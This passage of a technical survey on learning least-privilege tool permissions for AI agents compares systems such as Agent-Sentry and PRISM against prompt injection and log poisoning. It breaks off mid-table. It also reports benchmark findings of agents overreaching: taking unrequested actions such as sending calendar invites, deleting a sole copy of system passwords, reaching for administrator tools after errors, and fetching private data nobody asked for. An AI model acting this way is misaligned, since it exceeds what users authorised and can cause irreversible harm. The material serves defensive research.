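|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Other tasks in the same benchmark | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Native-Trace Bench | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Half of Native-Trace Bench | The other half | 70.6% / 90.8% | 84.9% / 94.7% |
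| Four fifths of Native-Trace Bench | The remaining fifth | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |

In the last two rows, the classifier also trained on a tenth of Agent-Sentry Bench because the 126 normal runs in Native-Trace Bench were too few.

When the requests changed, the share of normal runs that the classifier version stopped rose from 3.6% to 35.6%. For the fleet that makes 400 runs a day, that is a rise from 14 stopped runs a day to 142. By the bound on drift, a rise this large implies that the two sets of normal runs differ by a total variation distance of roughly 0.32 or more. Sequeira and Iqbal attribute the rise partly to normal payments whose details all come from a file, which look much like attacks to the classifier because they were rare in its training data. They also note that the second benchmark contains new sequences of tools.

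A change of model may have contributed. Sequeira and Iqbal recorded Agent-Sentry Bench mainly with Qwen 3.5 and Native-Trace Bench mainly with GPT-4o-mini. The agent's model generates the provenance, so the provenance of the same action could differ between models. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing the model from that of changing the requests.

Agent-Sentry's block rate for attacks fell much less than its acceptance rate for normal work, so the main problem this kind of drift causes for an operator is false denials. In a separate test, rewording the planted instructions also made little difference to blocking, with rates between 90.8% and 92.3% across three wordings. Agent-Sentry checks where a value came from, which the attacker's wording doesn't change.

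The results in the table also suggest that having recent logs matters more than having many. With the hand-written checks, about 63 normal runs from Native-Trace Bench gave better results on that benchmark than all 3,299 from Agent-Sentry Bench. The evidence is thin, because the shopping agent had only 11 normal runs, so one run moves its score by nine percentage points. Still, the result is consistent with the theory that more data of the old kind does little to protect against drift.

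The figures in the paper's abstract are higher, at 95.1% of normal runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked. Sequeira and Iqbal got them by fitting hand-written checks to every trace in Native-Trace Bench and then testing the checks on those same traces. They did this for a fair comparison with Progent, whose policies already cover the whole benchmark. The figures for unseen tasks, 87.1% and 93.2%, are a better guide to what an operator could expect.

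### Learned tool order and other models

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also learns the order in which an agent uses its tools, along with the conditions for using them. In the paper's example, an agent at a clinic records a patient's symptoms, analyses them and suggests a department. From past runs, TraceAegis learns this order and rules such as sending patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. It flags a run that suggests a department too early, or that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat clinic.

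Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic. With the best of five language models, TraceAegis caught 289 of the abnormal runs. The reported scores imply that it also flagged about 10 of 300 normal runs. In a test inside a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 attacks that altered the sequence of steps.

TraceAegis assumes that new data can add relationships between tools but "cannot invalidate previously discovered relationships". If the clinic closes a department, more logging will not remove the rule that sends patients there. Like the routine updates in NSX, this design can repair false denials but leaves stale grants in place. To remove them, an operator would have to discard the old runs and learn the rules again.

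Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, compare the order in which different models use tools. They build a finite-state machine, a map of the steps that may follow each activity, such as a tool call or a message to the user. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, one map built from four models' runs covered every step that each model took. They take this as evidence that the software and tasks around an agent shape its behaviour more than the model does.

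The perfect score is weak support for that view. A map built from all four models' runs contains nearly every step those models took, so it would also fit the runs of four models that behaved quite differently. The maps for individual models are more informative. They contained almost the same activities and shared 80–92% of the transitions between activities. On these tasks, a list of tool names learned from one model would probably suit another, but a strict rule on their order could block some of the transitions the models don't share. Cho and colleagues use their maps to predict steps and failures, and do not count refusals.

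*OpenClawBench* (2026) tests the effect of a new model more cleanly, though on a detector of abnormal runs rather than on permissions. The detector was normally trained on runs from six models. When it was retrained without one model's runs, it scored an F1 of 0.767 on them, compared with 0.793 when they were included in training. This small drop suggests that changing only the model may do limited damage, but the result comes from one excluded model and one training run.

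Cho and colleagues also give a formula for how many runs it takes to record the transitions:

Runs needed ≥ (1 / p) × ln(r / δ)

Here r is the number of transitions, p is the share of runs that include the rarest one, and δ is the accepted chance of missing at least one. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, each in at least 1% of runs, limiting the chance of missing any to 5% requires about 693 runs, more than ten times AgentGuardian's staging sample. If the rarest transition appears in only one run in 1,000, the number rises to about 6,930. Like the Good-Turing estimate, the formula assumes independent runs and unchanging behaviour.

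### How the tests divided their data

None of these experiments trained on an earlier period and tested on a later one:

- Abaev and colleagues divided generated requests 60 to 40, without regard to time.
- Sequeira and Iqbal divided their data by task and kept every paraphrase of a task in the same part. This prevents the system from training on one wording of a task and being tested on another.
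- Liu and colleagues generated their runs for the benchmark and did not collect them from an agent in use over time.
- Cho and colleagues used random splits, with 80% of the runs for training and 20% for testing.

Sanders and Yue rejected random splits for cloud logs because they hide changes in people's work. Splitting generated runs by date would achieve little, since the researchers produced them all under much the same conditions. A useful test would have to change something on purpose. Of the experiments on permissions, only Sequeira and Iqbal's transfer between benchmarks comes close. The choice of test can affect results considerably. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) cites a study by Le and Zhang in which the selection of training data, the grouping of log entries and noise all materially changed anomaly detectors' scores.

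Like the cloud studies, Sequeira and Iqbal tested by replaying recorded behaviour. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) states the assumption behind such scores, that the system withholds the flagged call and the agent finds no other route. A live agent might retry a blocked attack through another tool, so the live block rate could be lower.

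Replay also reveals little about excess grants. As *Ajar* (2026) points out, a defence on an ordinary run decides only on the calls the agent proposes. If Invoice 1 never tries to schedule a payment during the test, its unnecessary permission to do so doesn't affect the score. *Ajar* instead presents the defence with possible calls at each step of a run and counts the unnecessary ones it would allow.

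### What a clean recording period assumes

AgentGuardian assumes that nothing misleading happens during staging. Agent-Sentry needs a label on every run, and Sequeira and Iqbal call a run normal if no source the agent could read contained planted instructions. They can be certain of this because they planted the instructions themselves, but a company that records an agent reading real email can't be certain which runs are normal.

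One contaminated run can change what these systems learn. In AgentGuardian, a single staging run adds an arrow to the graph of permitted tool orders, and one very long input raises the length limit for similar calls. Agent-Sentry's rule-based version allows a blocking rule only if it has never matched a call labelled normal, so an attack mislabelled as normal disqualifies every blocking rule that matches it. Similar calls may then go to the model judge. Neither paper reports a test with a contaminated run.

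Planted instructions are a realistic way to corrupt an agent's logs. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack in which a prompt injection misleads an agent during trace collection, and a second agent trained on those traces learns the bad behaviour. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) finds that an attacker can corrupt an agent's training data by controlling either a small fraction of the contributed traces or content that the agent reads. These attacks target model training, but logs used to learn permissions are open to the same manipulation. Someone could also alter a log after it is recorded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent traces and related topics in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) and found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

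Luo and colleagues point out that a log without attacks may still contain overreach, in which an agent used access that its task did not authorise, and that role mining treats this access as legitimate.

Abaev and colleagues suggest removing rare inputs from the staging log or having IT staff review them. Automatic removal would discard rare legitimate work, as Ben Naim's minimum counts would. Strict supervision during staging has a similar drawback, because a recording of only prepared, valid requests may leave out much of the unusual but legitimate work that real users bring.

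A clean recording is harder to obtain when relearning, because the new runs come from an agent already in use. Sequeira and Iqbal propose updating Agent-Sentry periodically with new traces, but someone has to label them. If a company used Agent-Sentry's decisions as labels, about 3 in 100 successful attacks would enter the next training set labelled as normal behaviour, even at the block rate from the easier test. Normal runs it had wrongly stopped would be labelled as attacks, so relearning could reinforce those false denials.

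*ActGov* (2026) relies less on a clean log. A language model drafts the rules from the tools' specifications, so the policy can include a permission that never appears in the log. The system then corrects the draft, using normal runs to find rules that are too strict and observed attacks to find missing conditions.

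## Experiments that remove tools, and whether a smallest permission set exists

Even a log free of attacks can't show which of an agent's tool calls were necessary. The direct test is to remove a tool and rerun the task.

### Calls that a task did not need

Models tend to use whatever tools they have. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple problems, only slightly fewer than on complex ones. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that models call available tools by default, even on tasks they could solve directly.

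Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared when models used a calculator with when they needed one, using 4,000 arithmetic problems. Four small open models first tried each problem ten times without a calculator. If any of a model's ten attempts at a problem failed, the calculator counted as necessary for that model on that problem. The models then tried the problems again with a calculator available. Qwen3-8B used it on 1,964 problems, but had solved 1,526 of those (78%) in all ten attempts without it. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator on 2,085 problems but used it on only 526 of them.

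The need for a tool also varied with the model. The calculator was necessary on 14% of the problems for Qwen3-8B and on 52% for Llama-3.2-3B. A company that switches models may therefore need a different list of tools, even if the tasks stay the same.

### Removing a tool and rerunning the task

PRISM, the system by Luo and colleagues, defines a tool's necessity for a task as the change in success when the tool is removed:

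Necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without the tool)

The experiment compares an agent's success with and without one tool, while the other available tools stay the same. Before each trial, a sandbox resets the simulated environment and shows the agent only the tools on the list being tested. Any difference in success then comes from the missing tool or from chance.

In one case, an assistant for software operations had 47 tools, of which 21 were high-risk, meaning they could do irreversible damage or leak data. One of its common tasks was to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With all 47 tools it succeeded 93% of the time. Luo and colleagues ran 64 trials on this kind of task, with these results:

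| Tool removed | Success | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| `cloud.read_file` | 5% | 0.88 |
| `tracker.create_issue` | 8% | 0.85 |
| `terminal.execute` | No clear change | About 0 |
| `mail.send` | No clear change | About 0 |

The agent had used `terminal.execute` to search the logs in 31% of its full-access runs, so a rule based on call frequency would permit that tool. Without the terminal, the agent read a mirrored copy of the logs through `cloud.read_file` and still finished the task. Removing the terminal matters for security because a terminal can run almost any command. Under the list PRISM produced, an attacker who planted instructions in a log could trigger only one high-risk action, creating an issue.

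Sixty-four trials are enough to detect a drop from 93% to 5%, but not a small drop. Even if Luo and colleagues had divided them among only five tools, each tool would have had about 13 trials, and a tool that the agent needs in one run out of 20 would probably look unnecessary. Removal trials, like short logs, can therefore miss rare needs.

Tools that can replace each other cause a different problem. Suppose a support agent can find a delivery date with either `search_orders` or `track_parcel`, and succeeds 95% of the time with either tool or both. Removing one tool doesn't change the success rate, so testing the tools one at a time would label both unnecessary, but removing both would cut the rate to 10%. This is why PRISM's definition depends on which other tools are available.

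Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, handles this by averaging a tool's effect over many combinations of the other tools to get a score called a Shapley value. Each of the two delivery tools would get half of the 0.85 difference, so neither would look useless, but the scores would not show that one of them is enough. Horovicz acknowledges that the method doesn't capture interactions between tools. The method also measures how closely the agent's answer resembles its full-access answer, not whether the task succeeded.

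### From trials to roles

The operations assistant's 47 tools allow about 140 trillion different lists, too many to test. PRISM runs 512 trials for each benchmark and trains a model to predict the chance that any given task will succeed with any given list. PRISM chooses trials whose outcome is hard to predict, and favors lists that are short or contain many high-risk tools.

Luo and colleagues checked the predictions against 5,312 results from real removals:

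| Method | Accuracy with one or two tools removed | Accuracy with 60–80% of tools removed |
|---|---|---|
| Call frequency | 66.8% | 55.4% |
| Asking the language model | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| Shapley values | 83.5% | 75.3% |
| PRISM | 88.7% | 81.4% |

The right-hand column is more relevant because PRISM's final lists keep an average of 9.9 tools out of 45.7. For lists of that length, nearly one prediction in five is wrong.

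The prediction model also assumes that adding a tool never makes success less likely. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes how plausible but unnecessary tools can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool or act too early. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption sometimes fails.

PRISM next groups the tasks into roles, each with its own list of tools, whereas the security groups described so far contain agents. With PRISM, an agent that does five jobs can get a different list for each one.

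PRISM forms the roles using an information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while keeping what is needed to predict an outcome. Here the data are records of runs and the outcome is task success. The method also penalises every tool on a role's list, with an extra penalty for high-risk tools.

The number of roles comes from a curve that plots two quantities against each other:

- **Rate** is the entropy of the roles in bits. Eight equally common roles give 3 bits.
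- **Distortion** is the average predicted chance that a task fails with its role's list.

With too few roles, unrelated tasks share a list, so either some tasks fail or the list grows long. Each added role reduces this problem by less than the one before. PRISM stops at the knee, where the curve bends most sharply, and this gave an average of 6.7 roles. When Luo and colleagues clustered the tasks without the bottleneck, they got 13.1 roles and slightly lower success.

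An agent needs its permissions before it makes its first call, so a separate model, the router, assigns each new task to a role from the task description alone. An attacker who plants text in an email or a log therefore can't change the role unless the user copies that text into the request. The router chose the right role 94.6% of the time. When the router's confidence is low, PRISM permits only the tools that the two most likely roles share and requires the user's approval for any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions, which would be about 27 a day for a fleet that makes 400 runs a day.

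### Blast radius

Two lists of permitted tools can be the same length but give an attacker very different access. PRISM measures this access with the blast radius, the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach after taking over one permitted tool.

The calculation starts from a map of which tools can feed which others. PRISM draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first returns a type of data that the second requires. It also draws one if values from the first tool's output often reappeared in the second tool's input during full-access runs. It then follows the arrows from an entry tool, using only permitted tools:

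Blast radius = high-risk tools reachable from the entry tool / all high-risk tools

In the earlier company example, eight of the 13 tools can change, send or execute something. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in an invoice. The name on the invoice can be passed to `lookup_supplier`, and the supplier number can be passed to `post_entry` and `schedule_payment`. The attack therefore reaches two of the eight tools, a blast radius of 25%. Removing `schedule_payment` halves it to 12.5%.

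PRISM looks for the list with the smallest blast radius from the attacker's best entry point, among lists that keep predicted success above a set level. The measure counts all high-risk tools equally, so a payment adds no more than a test run. In a check of 200 combinations of lists and entry points, the map covered 93.8% of the tools an attacker actually reached. It missed cases where the agent passed on a credential in its own words.

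### How PRISM compares with role mining

The comparison covered 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks: AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu. Luo and colleagues gave two role-mining methods the call records from full-access runs. They also tested versions of PRISM with one part missing:

| Method | Task success | Roles | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 1 | 100% |
| Role mining | 64.2% | 18.3 | 58.6% |
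| Role mining that tolerates noise | 67.8% | 15.6 | 61.7% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 6.7 | 15.9% |
| PRISM with call frequency instead of removal trials | 69.5% | 10.8 | 31.2% |
| PRISM without the attacker model | 77.8% | 6.7 | 27.3% |

Role mining did badly on both success and security. Luo and colleagues explain that it discarded necessary tools that were rarely used, and kept high-risk tools because agents called them often. They don't describe how they assigned tasks to the mined roles, and poor assignments could have caused some of the failures.

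The fifth row isolates the effect of the removal trials by replacing them with call frequency. Success fell by 8.7 percentage points and the blast radius nearly doubled, which is good evidence that frequency is a poor guide to necessity. But even this version had about half the blast radius of role mining, so much of PRISM's advantage comes from its other parts. One of these is the search that directly minimises blast radius, which is also the measure the comparison uses to score every method.

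A more independent test used 486 prompt injections from AgentDojo. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access, 20.5% with Progent's hand-written policies, and 6.1% with PRISM. Most of PRISM's remaining failures were on tasks that needed a high-risk tool anyway.

PRISM's success rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than with full access, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the fleet would have about five more failed runs a day. Role mining would cause 46 to 61 more failed runs a day.

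### Limits of removal trials

Luo and colleagues ran every trial in a simulation, where tools return a narrower range of results than in production. A file copy that is always available in the sandbox may be missing when a real agent needs it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. Success varied little between them, but the paper doesn't report enforcing roles learned with one model on another. It also describes no separate set of tasks for testing the finished roles, so the results may be better than a company would get on new work.

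PRISM can write permissions for a new agent that has no call history, but it needs a representative set of tasks, so it still relies on stationarity of the tasks instead of the calls. Luo and colleagues say that if new kinds of work become common and nobody updates the roles, success will fall and users will have to approve more requests. They did not study how roles change over a long deployment.

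The trials also need a sandbox that can undo every action and a reliable way to judge success. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, avoid trials by using a declaration of what each tool requires and produces. Their software identifies the tools that lead to the goal and withholds the risky ones until a trusted step has authorised them. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email is never offered `send_email`. In a synthetic benchmark with 100 tools, this stopped every injected high-risk call, though the result depends on correct declarations and on attackers being unable to forge the authorisation. Luo and colleagues found that static analysis of tool connections missed many necessary tools, because agents often pass information between tools in ways that no declaration describes.

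### What removal costs newer models

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested agents using 12 models current in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 programming tasks. The agents first had full control of the machine, then worked under a strict policy that removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to approved sites.

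Of the 89 tasks, 82 remained solvable. For 50 of these, the benchmark's own solution still worked. For the other 32, it failed, but Davidovich and colleagues found another solution that the policy allowed. The benchmark's solutions to those 32 tasks therefore used removed permissions that the tasks did not require.

Agents still did worse without them:

| Tasks | Success with full access | Success under the strict policy | Average cost under the strict policy |
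|---|---|---|---|
| 50 where the standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| 32 that needed another solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

Across all 82 tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. When agents failed, they usually ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and rarely gave up early. On one task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded about as often as before, but its median cost nearly tripled because it built replacements for what the policy blocked. PRISM counts only success or failure, so it could remove a permission that saves a lot of time and money without recording any loss.

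### When several smallest sets exist

In the delivery example, the company can drop `search_orders` or `track_parcel`, but not both. Either way, it can remove nothing more from the resulting list, and further trials won't show which list is smaller. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that the authority a task needs may have no unique minimum, because one plan might use a local secret and another a remote service.

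Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, shows that this can happen even when the plan is fixed. Cloud providers grant access in bundles, which Google calls scopes and Microsoft calls permissions, and a bundle often covers more operations than a task needs. The two accounting roles from the role-mining example are bundles of this kind. An agent that only needs to look up suppliers could take the bookkeeping role, which also lets it read invoices and post entries, or the payments role, which also lets it schedule payments. Neither role contains the other. The payments role has fewer permissions, but many companies would consider it more dangerous.

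Xu compares sets of bundles by the operations they allow. A set is sufficient if it covers every operation in the task. It is minimal if no other sufficient set allows only some of the same operations and nothing else. Xu applied this definition to the tables that Microsoft publishes for Graph, its interface to services such as email and user accounts, and to those that Google publishes for 517 of its interfaces:

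| Source of tasks | Tasks | Tasks with several minimal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all operations on one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Google's rate is lower, probably because its scopes are narrower. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so the percentages describe the tables rather than the work agents do. In a third collection, drawn from 1,263 published interface descriptions, none of 1,500 tasks had more than one minimal set. Most of those descriptions record only how a caller logs in, so they could hardly show alternative minimal sets.

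### The BigQuery example

BigQuery is Google's service for analysing large datasets. For the task of reading information about BigQuery projects, Xu finds two minimal scopes:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company worried about leaks might prefer the first scope, which reaches less of its data, while one worried about damage might prefer the second, which can change less of it. Xu estimated the numbers in the third column mainly from the type of web request, which may be why a read-only scope appears to allow 61 changes.

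This tie may come from a gap in the data. Google Cloud's *Method* page for `projects.getServiceAccount`, one of the two calls that read project information, lists another sufficient scope, `bigquery.readonly`, as does its page for the other call, `projects.list`. This scope presumably allows less than `bigquery`, in which case `bigquery` isn't minimal. An older client library on Hackage, a repository of Haskell software, omits the scope for `projects.getServiceAccount`, so Google's records have differed. The machine-readable table that Xu used apparently omits it too. Xu calls the amount of overlap in the tables a lower bound because the tables leave out finer restrictions, but a missing scope can create a false tie.

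In a Microsoft example of the same form, an agent can manage application registrations with either one permission that allows 243 operations, 153 of which change something, or a pair of permissions that allows 297 operations, 20 of which change something. For some other tasks, the number of operations allowed differs much more between minimal sets. One minimal set for editing a message in a Teams channel allows 6 operations, while another allows 265.

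### Algorithms that return one answer

An algorithm that returns a single list needs a rule for choosing between minimal sets. It might choose the set with the fewest operations, minimise a calculated score as MiniScope does, or keep the first set it finds. The rule determines which risk the company accepts, often without anyone noticing. For example, an algorithm would select `bigquery` if it minimised the number of operations, but `cloud-platform.read-only` if it minimised only those that make changes.

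A single risk score often fails to distinguish between alternative permissions. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and in its two main modes, both permissions have the same rating in 67–74% of the competing pairs. One permission that reaches 355 operations has the highest rating, as does an alternative for the same task that reaches only 11. More detailed measures can disagree with each other. Xu compared the number of operations, the number of changes, the number of services and access to administrative functions. Two of these four measures ranked the alternatives in opposite orders for 28.7% of the Google pairs and 16–23% of the pairs in Microsoft's two main modes.

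Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves access. PRISM similarly offers several lists for each role. In the log-search case, however, one alternative replaced `tracker.create_issue` with `tracker.comment`, although removing `tracker.create_issue` had cut success to 8%. PRISM scores candidate lists with its prediction model, so a wrong prediction may explain why it offered this one. An administrator should test a proposed list in the sandbox before choosing it.

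Letting the agent choose its permission set makes the result less predictable. For each of 98 kinds of task, Xu showed six frontier models the names of the minimal permission sets and asked each model to pick one. All six picked the same set for only 39.8% of the kinds of task. In a separate test that asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in 73.7% of cases.

These were choices from a menu, but if working agents vary in the same way, permissions learned from their logs will vary too. Suppose Support 1 finds delivery dates with `search_orders` and Support 2 uses `track_parcel`. A shared list of every tool the group's members used will contain both, although one would do. If the company gives each agent its own list and a model update then leads Support 1 to prefer `track_parcel`, the gateway will refuse those calls even though the agent's work hasn't changed.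 If the agent still tries `track_parcel` first each time, `search_orders` will also become a stale grant.

Providers can remove some of these choices by offering narrower permissions. In the main Google and Microsoft samples, between 41% and 67% of the competing pairs had no clear trade-off between reach and changes, and one set reached every service that the other did, but not every operation. In these pairs, Xu repeatedly finds a broad permission for a small area competing with a narrow permission for a large one, and suggests adding an intermediate permission. A company that writes its own MCP servers could do the same by adding a tool that returns only the delivery date.

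## Experiments on agents that have more access than the task needs

An agent with unrestricted tools may use some that its task did not authorise, even when nobody is attacking it. The log then records those uses, and a policy learned from the log permits them. Abaev and colleagues keep misleading requests out of their staging period, but this does not prevent the problem, because the agent can overstep on honest requests too.

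### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, security and office work. Each task can be finished by a permitted route, but also offers a tempting shortcut that the agent is not authorised to take. In this paper, "authorization drift" means overreach within a single run, which is different from the change over weeks or months that makes a learned policy go out of date.

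In one task, a user asks for a poll on Meetlark, a scheduling service. The agent should close the poll once four people have voted and report the winning time. It needs only `create_poll`, `get_poll_results` and `close_poll`, but it has ten tools. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished the task, took three further actions, and then told the user that it had sent calendar invitations and saved a summary, neither of which the user had requested. A field in a tool's reply had marked an invitation as recommended. Cao and colleagues distinguish such hints from prompt injection because they contain no commands, though a recommendation is close to a command.

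The experiment covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Completed the task | Overreached | Completed it without overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
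| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The most capable models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, overreached in 43–61% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overreached, but it rarely finished its tasks. If a company recorded such a model to get a log without overreach, the log would lack many calls that the work needs, and the policy learned from it would cause false denials.

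Most of the overreach was avoidable. Cao and colleagues analysed 644 of the tasks, with up to 32 runs of each by eight models. For 86.18% of these tasks, at least one run succeeded without overreach. Of the rest, 54 were never completed and 35 were completed only with overreach. One success in 32 runs is a lenient standard, however, and on average only 33.7% of a task's runs succeeded without overreach.

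One human annotator checked 20 randomly chosen tasks. All 20 had natural instructions, consistent environments and well-designed temptations, but the permitted route passed in only 14, and the success criteria also passed in 14. Twelve tasks passed all five checks. A route could fail for a minor reason, such as an unnecessary step, or because the agent had no way to find a value it needed. In the second case, leaving the route might be reasonable. Because the sample was small, the true share of tasks with a sound route could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

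The way Cao and colleagues selected tasks also raised the overreach rates. They ran two models four times each on every draft task, and a draft passed automatically only if the models overreached in at least two of the eight runs. An AI critic revised the drafts that failed, sometimes by making overreach more tempting, and people reviewed those that still failed. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark an "opportunity-conditioned stress test" and say it does not estimate how common overreach is in ordinary use.

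### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent can also use more privilege than a task needs while staying within its authority. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 scenarios. Each scenario had six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Two AI judges and two human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and audit log, while one of the higher-privilege tools writes directly to the employee database.

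The ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

Errors made over-privileged choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. General safety training did not reliably reduce these choices. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to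 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The experiment covered eight models and 27,456 runs in October 2026. The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

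| Added information | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times, as a control | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a powerful one, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction was to retry at the same privilege level, which probably explains why it prevented more of these switches than the labels did. The labels separated ordinary tools from powerful ones perfectly in every scenario, but a company's own labels would probably be less accurate.

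The "at any point" column matters most for learned permissions, because a log records a powerful tool whenever the agent uses it. Without labels or the instruction, two of the eight models used a powerful tool in more than 87% of scenarios. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, the two smaller Qwen models used one in only 6–8% of scenarios. A brief outage during the observation window could therefore put administrator tools on the learned list, and they would stay there after the outage ended.

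### Extra requests for private data

A user who asks a banking agent for a balance needs one tool call, but the agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured such extra calls with 720 requests in eight fields, each with six tools. Seven models called 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as the requests needed. Precise requests led to almost no extra calls, while vague versions of the same requests led to 2.7 times as many calls as necessary.

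The benchmark defines extra calls by a literal reading of the user's request, so some may be welcome. Human judges rated 340 extra calls and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. For precise requests, they found 28 of 30 extra calls unwanted.

Different models tended to make the same extra calls. The average overlap between two models' sets of extra tools was 0.76, where 1 means identical sets. Pooling logs from several agents therefore would not remove the overreach. Even if a company permitted only the tools that most members of a security group used, it could still permit the extra tools those members had in common.

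The extra calls almost disappeared when the prompt's permission list contained exactly the tools that the request needed, and their number rose roughly in proportion when Zhang, Wan and colleagues added unnecessary tools. This is a particular problem for groups, because merging agents creates excess grants. If the agents start using those grants, the next log will show them in regular use, and relearning will keep them.

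### How the recording set-up affects the log

How much overreach a log contains depends on the software around the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products about 7,500 times on 500 scenarios. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

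Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, overreached in 0.2–4.5%. When all the products used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate still ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%.

Stating the task's limits in the prompt also reduced overreach. In paired scenarios, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left out what it was allowed to do, and in none when the prompt included it. A company could therefore state the scope in every prompt during the observation window to keep overreaching calls out of the log. If users later omit the scope, the agent may attempt calls that are not in the log, and refusing them at the gateway would be correct.

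These scenarios also give agents unusual opportunities to overreach. *SNARE* (2026) reports overreach on 19.51% of coding tasks, again in scenarios built to elicit it. *SkillScope* (2026), which is closer to ordinary conditions, examined 68,312 real agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do) and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of them, or 9.6%. This figure is a share of packages, so it does not measure how often agents overreach in everyday runs.

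### What a frequency threshold would keep

Ben Naim's rule automatically permits behaviour that occurs more than five times across more than three sessions. In the Meetlark task, ten models made four runs each, and 19 of the 40 runs overreached. Sixteen of those runs called `get_voter_profiles` and 12 called `send_calendar_invite`, so the rule would permit both tools. The three necessary tools each appeared in at least 20 runs. To exclude the unauthorised tools and be sure of keeping the necessary ones, the company would have to set the threshold in the narrow gap between 16 and 20 runs, and it could not work out where to set it from the counts alone.

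Repeating the same tasks does not solve this. The three models that overreached most in the benchmark did so in about 83–86% of their runs on tasks where they overreached at least once.

The problem is worse when necessary calls are rare. Suppose a fleet's log contains 2,000 independent runs, and the company permits any tool that appears in more than five of them:

| Kind of call | Share of runs | Expected runs in the log | Chance that the rule permits it |
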